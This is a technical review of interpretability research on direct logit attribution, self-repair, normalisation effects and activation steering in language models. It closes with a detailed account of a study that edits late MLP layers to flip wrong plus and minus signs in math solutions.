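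$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2} ,$$

where $b$ is the component's output and $a$ is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that the output is still fully present, and a ratio of 0 means that nothing of it remains along its own direction.

For the head L0H2 (layer 0, head 2), the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2 reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed about 91% of its output in the median case. Janiak and colleagues then subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the six heads use to compute their value vectors. With this change, the ratio after layer 2 was 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on L0H2's output being present in that input.

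The researchers then computed DLA scores for L0H2 and for the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on it. They scored the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 text samples. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so the erasing heads remove, on average, about 0.61 of each logit that L0H2 seems to add.

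Suppose L0H2 has a score of 3 on some prompt and the erasing heads contribute −1.8 in response. Doubling L0H2's output directly adds 3 logits. It also doubles what the erasing heads receive from L0H2, and if they respond in proportion, they subtract another 1.8 logits, so the total gain is only 1.2. Deleting L0H2 likewise lowers the logit by 1.2 instead of 3.

Using the scores as strengths would scale the erasing heads too. With $\beta = 0.1$, and with the six heads treated as one component, L0H2 gets a multiplier of 1.3 and the erasing heads get 0.82. Their joint contribution becomes

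$$1.3 \cdot 3 - 0.82 \cdot 1.3 \cdot 1.8 \approx 2.0 .$$

This is a gain of 0.8 logits, compared with 0.36 from scaling L0H2 alone and about 1.2 in the linear model without later responses. Weakening the erasing heads therefore recovers part of the lost effect.

The response can't stay proportional at very large multipliers, because the erasing heads read a normalised stream. Once L0H2's output makes up most of that stream, enlarging it further barely changes their input, so they leave most of the increase unerased.

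Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts on which DLA is misleading. They chose four tokens whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's output, and for each token they wrote a prompt that makes it the model's top prediction. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for example, the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". L0H2 had a substantial DLA score on all four prompts. They then replaced the head's input with its input on 300 random samples of unrelated text, and the score hardly changed. The same replacement greatly changed the scores of the other high-scoring heads they tested.

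L0H2 therefore favours "bottom" over "top" whatever the text is about. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. That seems slightly too strong, because the head still adds its vector to the residual stream, even though the vector doesn't depend on the text being about cupboards. The replacement test also measured only the head's own score, so it doesn't show how much the model's output would change without the head.

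A constant contribution like this produces a large DLA score but a small patching score, which may explain the difference in scale on the Poland prompt. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing DLA on varied prompts with different correct answers and using activation patching alongside it.

### Corrections between neighbouring layers

Larger models show a related pattern. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are vectors of equal length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

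To test whether the second layer reacts to the first, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied the first layer's output by numbers between 0 and 2 before the second layer read it. The second layer's opposition to the first grew almost linearly with the multiplier. When they removed the first layer's output, the similarity became positive, which means the second layer put back some of what was missing. Above a multiplier of 2, the correction started to weaken. They suggest that this may be why steering often needs very large coefficients, but they did not test steering.

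The correction also varies by direction. The researchers computed how the second layer of such a pair responds to small changes along the fifty directions in which the first layer's output was strongest, which together account for at least 15% of its variance. The responses clustered around −1, which cancels the change, and 0.5, which enlarges it by half. So after one more layer, the ratio of the total effect to the direct effect could be 0 for one direction and 1.5 for another, and a single constant can't convert direct effects into total effects for both.

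The consequences for DLA are less certain, because these measurements cover whole output vectors rather than their projections on an answer direction. The corrections are also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, whereas components with high DLA scores are often near the end. GPT-2 showed no such pattern, so this mechanism probably doesn't explain why the DLA scores failed on the Poland prompt.

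### How much of a removed contribution comes back

The first broad measurements of self-repair date from 2023 and 2024. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They expected each ablation to lower the logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since it might also damage later computations, but for most prompts and layers the logit fell by less.

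Two responses in later layers made the total effect of ablating a layer smaller than its direct effect. A later attention layer sometimes increased its own contribution, which is called the Hydra effect, and late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading token lowered it less. These responses were strongest when middle layers were ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logits. Early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them had large total effects.

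Results for individual heads are less consistent. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and repeated the test on other models. On average, later parts of the model restored some of the loss, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes they restored more than the head had contributed, so the model did better without it. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M had significant direct effects, but these had no clear relation to the change in the logit when the head was ablated. A correction factor based on averages would therefore be wrong on many prompts.

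A newer study measures how repair depends on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the indirect-object task and ablated retrieval heads, which copy the right name to the output. They divided the fall in the logit difference exactly into four parts:

$$\text{fall} = D - R - B - N .$$

$D$ is the summed DLA score of the ablated heads. $R$ is the gain from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name that earlier heads have promoted, and lower it less once those heads are ablated. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the changed normalisation scale.

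To compare models fairly, Gupta and colleagues estimated the effect in each of ablating heads whose scores add up to 0.5 logits. The table shows the smallest and largest of six Pythia models. The third row comes from a separate test that removed about 0.8 logits.

| Quantity | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression before ablation, relative to the logit difference | 25% | 5% |
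| Loss remaining after copy suppression weakens | 27% | almost 90% |
| Share of that remainder restored by other heads | about 80% | about 9% |
| Final change in logit difference after removing 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.38 |

Ablating the heads slightly helped the right answer in the 410-million-parameter model, but in the 12-billion-parameter model about three-quarters of the predicted loss appeared at the output. If scaling a head's output works like deleting it, DLA scores for these heads would be a fair guide to an edit's effect in the larger model and useless in the smaller one.

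Model size is unlikely to be the only factor, because McGrath and colleagues found strong repair in a 7-billion-parameter model. They ablated whole layers on factual questions, while Gupta and colleagues removed selected heads on a single artificial task. Larger models may well show more repair on other tasks.

### Backups and counterweights

All these experiments removed or replaced a component's output, but a typical steering edit only makes that output somewhat larger or smaller. How much self-repair matters for such edits depends on its mechanism. A backup component that activates only when another is missing would reduce the effect of an ablation but not of a small scaling, while a component that always opposes another in proportion to its output would reduce both effects.

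An ablation tests only one intervention strength, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore varied the strength gradually in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements, such as simple factual claims, were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried a little over half of the preference for the correct verdict.

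The researchers set these neurons to a range of values. In their notation, a dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves a neuron at its original value, $\lambda = 0$ removes the difference between true and false statements, and $\lambda = -1$ gives the neuron the value it has on the opposite statement. They then measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

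Of 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they opposed the neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error within 9% of each component's range. On this account, the counterweights already oppose the neurons before an ablation, and the ablation activates no new mechanism but reduces their opposition by weakening the signal they respond to.

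This is good evidence against a simple emergency backup, at least on this task. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers picked components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The response also levelled off at doses beyond −1, and they did not test doses above 1, which would amplify the original signal.

If the linear response holds more generally, the effect of halving a component's output falls short of its predicted value by the same proportion as the effect of deleting it. A researcher could then ablate each component on a shortlist, divide the measured effect by the DLA score, and use the ratio to correct the predicted effect of milder edits. But these ablations already measure the total effects, so the researcher would no longer need the direct ones.

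### The share due to normalisation

Part of the repair involves no later head or MLP layer. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual stream, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the scale before and after the ablation, $Y$ the original logit and $\Delta d$ the change in the head's own contribution. For a head with no later components, Rushing and Nanda derive

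$$\Delta Y = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) Y + \frac{S}{S'}\, \Delta d .$$

If a logit is 15, a head contributed 0.5 to it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They describe this figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating. They later give 30% as an upper figure for a different quantity, normalisation's average share of the self-repair.

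Newer studies found a smaller role for normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and other components for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation. In the four models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the components they checked.

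The choice of measure may explain some of this disagreement. Rushing and Nanda tracked the logit of one token, while the newer studies tracked differences between logits. The first term of the equation is proportional to $Y$. If $Y$ is a logit difference of 2 and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the change is $0.04 - 0.51 = -0.47$, so normalisation restores only 0.04.

Baroni and colleagues measured an average error of 49% for DLA in GPT-2 Small, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They scored only the logit of the correct next token, so the error for a logit difference could be considerably smaller.

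As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small for just as long with its normalisation intact. DLA had an error of 58% in that model, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain why the error fell to zero in the model without normalisation.

Whether the 49% counts as an error in DLA depends on whether the definition of a direct effect lets the final scale change. Editing a real model changes that scale, so someone making an edit can't choose the definition that holds it fixed.

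### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons affect the output almost entirely by changing the final normalisation scale. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), an early description of these "entropy neurons", reports that raising the activation of one greatly increased the scale but left the ranking of the tokens largely unchanged. The logits moved closer together, so the model became less confident.

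*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how this is possible. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write large vectors almost entirely into these dimensions. This increases the stream's norm while adding little to any logit, so the final normalisation shrinks the contributions of all other components.

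Stolfo and colleagues set neurons in the last MLP layer to their average activations and measured the change in the model's loss, both with the normalisation scale free to change (the total effect) and with it fixed (the direct effect). The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA2 7B. Baroni and colleagues found that ablating the top three entropy neurons no longer affected the loss in the version of GPT-2 Medium without layer normalisation.

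An entropy neuron has a DLA score close to zero, so using the scores as strengths would leave it almost unedited. This matters little for flipping an answer, because dividing all logits by the same positive number can't change their order, but it matters more for changing the model's confidence. Suppose "Italy" leads "France" by 1 logit, which gives it a 73% chance in a choice between the two. Halving the final scale would double the lead and raise that chance to 88%, with no change in what any other component writes.

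### When a score misjudges an edit

DLA scores sometimes agree well with the effects of ablation. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning in people and language models, ablated individual heads and found that the effects aligned strongly with the heads' DLA scores on the study's own prompts. Researchers can therefore check agreement on their own task rather than assume DLA will fail.

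*reward-lens* (2026) found the opposite in reward models, which rate a response with a single number instead of predicting a word. The study scored 64 attention and MLP layers by their direct contribution to the rating and compared the sizes of these scores with patching effects. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.3 in any of six prompt categories, and it was negative in three. Each correlation came from only one pair of responses, so the exact values are unreliable.

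In one model, the last MLP layer had the highest score in the helpfulness category, 5.6 units of reward, but patching it had almost no effect. There are no later layers to compensate for the patch, so the most likely explanation is that this layer adds nearly the same amount on both inputs, as L0H2 does in GELU-4L. The first MLP layer had an unremarkable score but the largest patching effect, 30.3 units, presumably because every later layer depends on it.

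A low score for such an upstream component can be useful. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for heads that let one misleading example in a prompt sway the answer. It prefers DLA to patching because patching a head that merely detects the conflict removes the conflict, which makes the head look responsible for resolving it. This is a good reason to use DLA to find the heads that settle the answer. But upstream heads may be just as useful to an experimenter who wants to change the answer, and DLA gives them low scores.

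A DLA score overstates the effect of editing a component when later components counteract what it writes, as they do for L0H2 and for the retrieval heads in small Pythia models. If the opposing effect is larger than the direct contribution, the score has the wrong sign. The score understates the effect when later layers amplify the component's output or depend on information in it, and when the component acts through the normalisation scale. When these errors differ across the model, the scores emphasise the wrong components, for example by favouring late MLP layers over the early layers that supply their input.

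If a component adds the same vector on every prompt, its score doesn't help explain why the model chose a particular answer on a given prompt. Scaling up the component can still change the logits, because it adds more of that vector.

These errors are easiest to rule out in the last layer. Only the final normalisation follows the MLP layer there, so the MLP's score should predict the effect of a small edit once the experimenter accounts for the change in scale. For earlier components, a quick test is to run the model with the component's multiplier at 0.9 and then at 1.1. If the score $d_i$ predicts the effect well, the logit difference should change by about $0.2\,d_i$ between the two runs.

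## Whether a well-located component can be steered

Two studies from before 2026 cast doubt on the common assumptions that a successful edit proves researchers found the right component and that a located component is the natural place to edit. Neither study used direct logit attribution.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. Hase and colleagues located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's token embeddings, restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They then replaced the facts with false ones using ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single MLP layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect there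 (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effects raised this only to 94.8%. For other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, so an edit to one layer can override what another has stored.

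Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make Alpaca-7B more truthful. They chose the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated truthful answers from false ones. Adding a standard steering vector at these heads worked much better than adding one at 16 random heads. But when they trained the edits to favour truthful answers, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as all the heads together. When they trained the edit at a single head, 5 of 24 randomly picked heads matched the result of training across all the heads, though none of the 5 separated true from false answers well.

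A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited component normally produces the behaviour. A failed edit may also be inconclusive, because the random heads looked useless for steering until Wang and Veitch found a better edit for them.

### One wrong sign in a long calculation

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) is the most direct test of steering at components chosen by DLA. The paper examines calculations in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B expanded a 4×4 determinant, wrote a minus before the third term where it needed a plus, and got 323 instead of 83.

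The study used 3,253 solutions to 4×4 determinant and integration-by-parts problems, some correct and some with sign errors, from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. It used 1,000 of them to choose the layers to edit and to set thresholds for success, and kept the other 2,253 for the final test. Six predictions for each model were recorded in a public code repository before its held-out solutions were scored. Of the 29 predictions with a threshold, 23 came true, including that steering would fail on Phi-4.

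For each solution, Agarwal and colleagues replayed the model's own text up to the token before the sign. They measured the lead, which is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign, and used DLA to split it among the layers. The MLP layers with the highest average scores were all late in the network. Counting from zero, they were layers 77 and 79 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and layers 37 and 39 of the 40 in Phi-4.

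The paper calls Phi-4 the best-localised of the five models, but its measure of localisation is weak. The measure is the share of wrong signs whose lead, read with the logit lens, peaks in the last quarter of the layers. This share was 97% for Phi-4 on determinants and 100% on integration, and at least 70% for every model and task. However, four of the five models also peaked in the last quarter on all 48 plain subtraction problems used as a control. Late peaks may be normal when a model writes a sign, and they don't show how many components are responsible for the sign.

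### Stamps and amplifiers

Two layers can have similar average DLA scores but work differently. On determinant errors, layer 79 of Llama added 1.13 logits to the written sign's lead when the model wrote a minus and 2.99 when it wrote a plus. Agarwal and colleagues call such a layer an amplifier because it strengthens whichever sign the model writes. Layer 75 of Qwen added 1.74 logits to the lead of a minus but reduced the lead of a plus by 0.72. They call this layer a stamp because it favours the minus in both cases.

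Both layers behaved the same way on correct answers, so they seem to write signs in general, with no special role in errors. Qwen can still write a plus because layer 77 then pushes strongly towards it and can outweigh the stamps. Other layers were harder to classify. Layer 58 of Gemma-3-27B was a stamp on determinant errors but an amplifier on correct determinants and on integration. Phi-4 had one layer of each kind.

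All the stamps favoured the minus sign. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this comes from mathematical writing, which marks negative results with a sign and usually leaves positive ones unmarked, but they didn't measure this in any training data. In a test on 49 short calculations, they found that one of Qwen's two stamps was already present before instruction tuning.

### Removing the minus direction

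Because only minuses had stamps, the researchers tried to remove the push towards a minus. They took the answer direction for minus against plus, folded in the gain of the final normalisation and scaled the result to length one. With $\hat d$ for this sign direction, $c$ for a layer's output and $\alpha$ for the dose, the edit is

$$c \;\to\; c - \alpha\,(c \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d .$$

The edit is a kind of activation scaling. It multiplies the part of the layer's output along the sign direction by $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the dose, and leaves the rest unchanged. A dose of 1 removes that part, a dose of 2 reverses it, and a dose of 3 reverses it and doubles its size. Under frozen normalisation, the edit changes the layer's DLA score from $d_i$ to $(1 - \alpha)\,d_i$.

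Agarwal and colleagues applied this edit to two layers in each model, only at the token before the sign. In the four models other than Phi-4, more signs flipped as the dose increased. Among 163 of Llama's held-out determinant errors, doses of 1, 2 and 3 flipped 14, 32 and 71 signs. Edits of the same size in a random direction flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minuses across all models and both tasks, so general disturbance can't explain the effect.

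The table shows results at a dose of 3. The third column covers held-out errors where the model wrote a minus. The last two columns show how often the same edit turned a correct sign into a wrong one, with both batches of solutions combined.

| Model | Task | Wrong minuses flipped | Correct minuses broken | Correct pluses broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Determinants | 17 of 41 (41%) | 74 of 126 (59%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
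| Gemma-3-27B | Integration | 15 of 28 (54%) | 64 of 175 (37%) | 0 of 25 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Determinants | 39 of 114 (34%) | 92 of 147 (63%) | 42 of 53 (79%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Integration | 39 of 56 (70%) | 86 of 114 (75%) | 79 of 85 (93%) |
| Phi-4-14B | Determinants | 5 of 122 (4%) | 2 of 176 (1%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |
| Phi-4-14B | Integration | 3 of 68 (4%) | 0 of 130 | 0 of 66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Determinants | 42 of 121 (35%) | 131 of 138 (95%) | 0 of 72 |
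| Llama-3.3-70B | Integration | 13 of 14 (93%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 0 of 46 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Determinants | 6 of 25 (24%) | 66 of 159 (42%) | 0 of 29 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Integration | 10 of 25 (40%) | 0 of 50 | no cases |

Whether a layer is a stamp or an amplifier helps predict the edit's side effects. A stamp pushes towards a minus even when the model writes a plus, so removing that push can only help the plus. The edit flipped none of Qwen's 104 wrong pluses on determinants and only 2 of Gemma's 131. Removing an amplifier's push weakens either sign. In Llama, the edit flipped 29 of 68 wrong pluses.

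### Why Phi-4 resisted

The edit moved Phi-4's logits by about as much as the DLA scores predicted. On held-out determinant errors, layers 37 and 39 had average scores of 1.67 and 1.16, so a dose of 3 should lower the lead by $3 \times (1.67 + 1.16) \approx 8.5$ logits. It lowered the lead by 8.0. (The two averages cover slightly different sets of errors.) The scores aren't always this accurate. In Llama, a dose of 1 at layer 79 alone lowered the lead by 0.86 logits, half of that layer's score of 1.72, even though no later layer could have interfered.

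Phi-4 kept its wrong signs because their leads were large. In the batch used to choose the layers, the median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits, compared with about 0.5 to 3 for Mistral-Small and 5.5 to 7.5 for most of the other sets of errors. On integration, most of Phi-4's leads were between 28 and 32. The strongest standard edit left about 58% of the lead on determinants and 51% on integration. Only two signs in this batch flipped at standard doses, and they had the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75 logits.

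Agarwal and colleagues give redundancy as the second cause. On determinants, fifteen of Phi-4's MLP layers pushed towards the written sign, and the two edited layers supplied only 19% of that push (26% on integration). If their scores of 1.67 and 1.16 make up 19% of the total, all fifteen layers together supply about 15 logits. Editing two layers leaves most of that push in place, even if no other layer reacts to the edit.

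To test the redundancy, the researchers replaced the fifteen layers' outputs with their averages. This lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits and flipped 4 of 61 determinant errors. On integration, it strengthened the wrong sign. They conclude that no small group of layers is essential to Phi-4's wrong signs.

The drop may also be small because averaging leaves a push towards the minus in place. Phi-4 wrote a minus in 94 of the 111 determinant solutions in that batch, so its average outputs probably contain a strong push in that direction. The results at layer 39 support this explanation, since it is the last layer and no later layer can compensate for changes to it. Subtracting the sign direction there at a dose of 3 lowered the lead by 3.55 logits, close to the 3.5 predicted from its DLA score, but ablating the layer lowered the lead by only 0.18. The paper describes this ablation as averaging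 in one appendix and as removing the sign direction in another, but the 0.18 fits averaging much better. The test with fifteen layers may therefore overstate how well Phi-4 copes without them.

A better test would subtract the sign direction from all fifteen layers at once. If their direct contributions add up to about 15 logits, a dose between 1 and 2 might flip a typical determinant error. Agarwal and colleagues don't report this test. They did try subtracting the direction at the usual two layers while also switching off some attention outputs. At a dose of 1, this lowered the lead on determinants by 6.7 logits, but the average lead was 19.5 and no signs flipped.

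### Doses calculated for each error

Editing this direction can change Phi-4's answers if the dose is large enough. At a dose of 12, editing layer 37 flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and editing layer 39 flipped 29 of 40 integration errors. But a dose of 12 multiplies the edited part of the output by −11. On integration, it shifted the lead by an average of 31.3 logits, more than the largest lead in the batch. Agarwal and colleagues regard this as overpowering the model rather than controlling it.

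Each error then received its own dose, calculated by dividing its lead by the measured rate at which that lead fell as the dose increased, with a cap of 15. This applies the earlier rule for turning a slope into a strength. These doses flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors, while a random direction flipped none.

The rule fails in half the cases or more because the slope doesn't stay constant. At high doses, the lead fell by only about half to two-thirds as much as the slope at a dose of 1 would suggest. The success rates are very uncertain because the test covered only 16 errors. But the test gave the rule a considerable advantage, since each dose came from the error's own measured response, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

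### Heads that DLA misjudged

The ablations also showed that DLA can miss useful components. Two attention heads in layer 60 of Gemma scored almost exactly zero, but on integration errors in the first batch, switching off one lowered the lead by 1.01 logits and switching off the other raised it by 1.36. On held-out errors, the effects shrank to −0.45 and +0.51, though the negative effect was still close to the −0.63 of Gemma's most influential MLP layer. The heads act on the sign indirectly, through later MLP layers.

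In Phi-4, by contrast, one head in layer 36 scored 2.89 logits on determinants, higher than any MLP layer, but switching it off lowered the lead by only 0.46. That effect vanished when the researchers repeated the test. Self-repair by later components could explain this.

Phi-4's MLP layers did poorly in a similar comparison. Ablating the five layers that the researchers had identified as most important using DLA lowered the lead on held-out determinant errors by 0.19 logits, while ablating random sets of five layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. DLA may therefore not have located the layers that matter most in Phi-4, which weakens the claim that steering failed on a well-located component.

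### The four models that did steer

Editing layers chosen by DLA, with a direction that needed no training, worked in four of the five models. V-Steer also succeeded by using DLA to choose heads. A high DLA score therefore seems to be a reasonable first guide to where to edit.

The edit is much less useful for correcting mistakes. In Llama it flipped 13 of 14 wrong minuses on integration but also broke 155 of 162 correct minuses across the two tasks, so a developer would have to know which minuses were wrong before applying it. The edit affects both kinds because the DLA scores identified layers that write a minus, and those layers do much the same thing whether the minus is right or wrong. Replacing these layers' outputs on wrong answers with their average outputs on correct answers also repaired almost nothing once the researchers compared answers with the same written sign.

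Mistral-Small's high flip rates are also less impressive than they look. Many of its signs had only a small lead over the alternative, so even a modest push could reverse them, and the edit made most of its correct plus signs wrong as well.

Agarwal and colleagues applied the same doses to layers in the middle of each network and saw almost no effect, but these controls don't show that only the chosen layers could have worked. The size of the edit depends on how much of a layer's output already points along the sign direction, so in a layer with a DLA score near zero, even a dose of 3 adds almost nothing. A fairer comparison would add a vector of equal length at the other layers, or train the best edit for each set of layers, as Wang and Veitch did for heads. Such training might also find an edit that steers Phi-4 at layers 37 and 39.

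All the results concern a single kind of mistake, and the main scores cover only the sign. The researchers couldn't score complete solutions at scale, because the text after a high dose often ended without a readable final answer. By the paper's count, 9 of Llama's 42 flips on determinants reversed a sign that was already correct. The highest flip rate, 93%, is based on 14 errors. There is also some doubt about Gemma, because one appendix lists layers 55 and 58 as fixed in advance, while another lists layers 58 and 60.

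### Predicting resistance before an edit

Agarwal and colleagues propose that subtraction works on stamps but that amplifiers resist it. Their own results don't support this rule well, since Llama has the clearest amplifier but also the highest flip rate. They correctly predicted that Phi-4 would resist, but they had set the thresholds for that prediction using the first batch of solutions. The result therefore shows that the resistance carries over to new problems, but not that someone could have predicted it from DLA alone.

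The size of the lead is a better guide, but it isn't enough by itself. On held-out integration errors, Llama's wrong signs had an average lead of 14.6 logits, not far below Phi-4's 19.5 on determinants. The same dose lowered the lead of wrong minuses by 20.7 logits in Llama and by only 9.0 in Phi-4. A useful prediction therefore has to compare the lead with the push that the edit can remove. If $Y$ is the lead and $S$ is the set of edited layers, the direct effects alone give a required dose of

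$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{Y}{\sum_{i \in S} d_i} .$$

For a typical determinant error in Phi-4, the required dose is $17.8 / 2.83 \approx 6.3$, about twice the highest standard dose. Layers 77 and 79 of Llama had average scores of 1.07 and 1.72, so overcoming a lead of 5.5 to 7.5 logits would require a dose of about 2.0 to 2.7. At a dose of 3, the edit flipped 44% of Llama's determinant errors with a positive lead, somewhat fewer than the formula suggests. Both checks use results that were already known, and nobody seems to have tested the formula's predictions on new models.

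Everything in the formula comes from an unedited run, although the paper states that researchers can measure the margin and redundancy only by intervening. Checking the estimate still requires an intervention, because later layers can change the slope and large doses reduce it.

The calculation should also use individual prompts instead of averages. Qwen's determinant errors had an average lead of 5.2 logits, and a dose of 3 lowered the lead of its wrong minuses by an average of 8.1, but only 24% of those minuses flipped. This may be because the edit removes more from signs with large leads, so a few of them can dominate the average shift without flipping.

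Editing more layers might help if the edited layers contribute only a small share of the total push. In Phi-4, the two edited layers contribute 19%, so a moderate edit to many layers is a more promising next step than an extreme edit to those two. If the required dose is still large after adding the other layers, the edit will probably either produce no flip or need a strength that damages the rest of the output.
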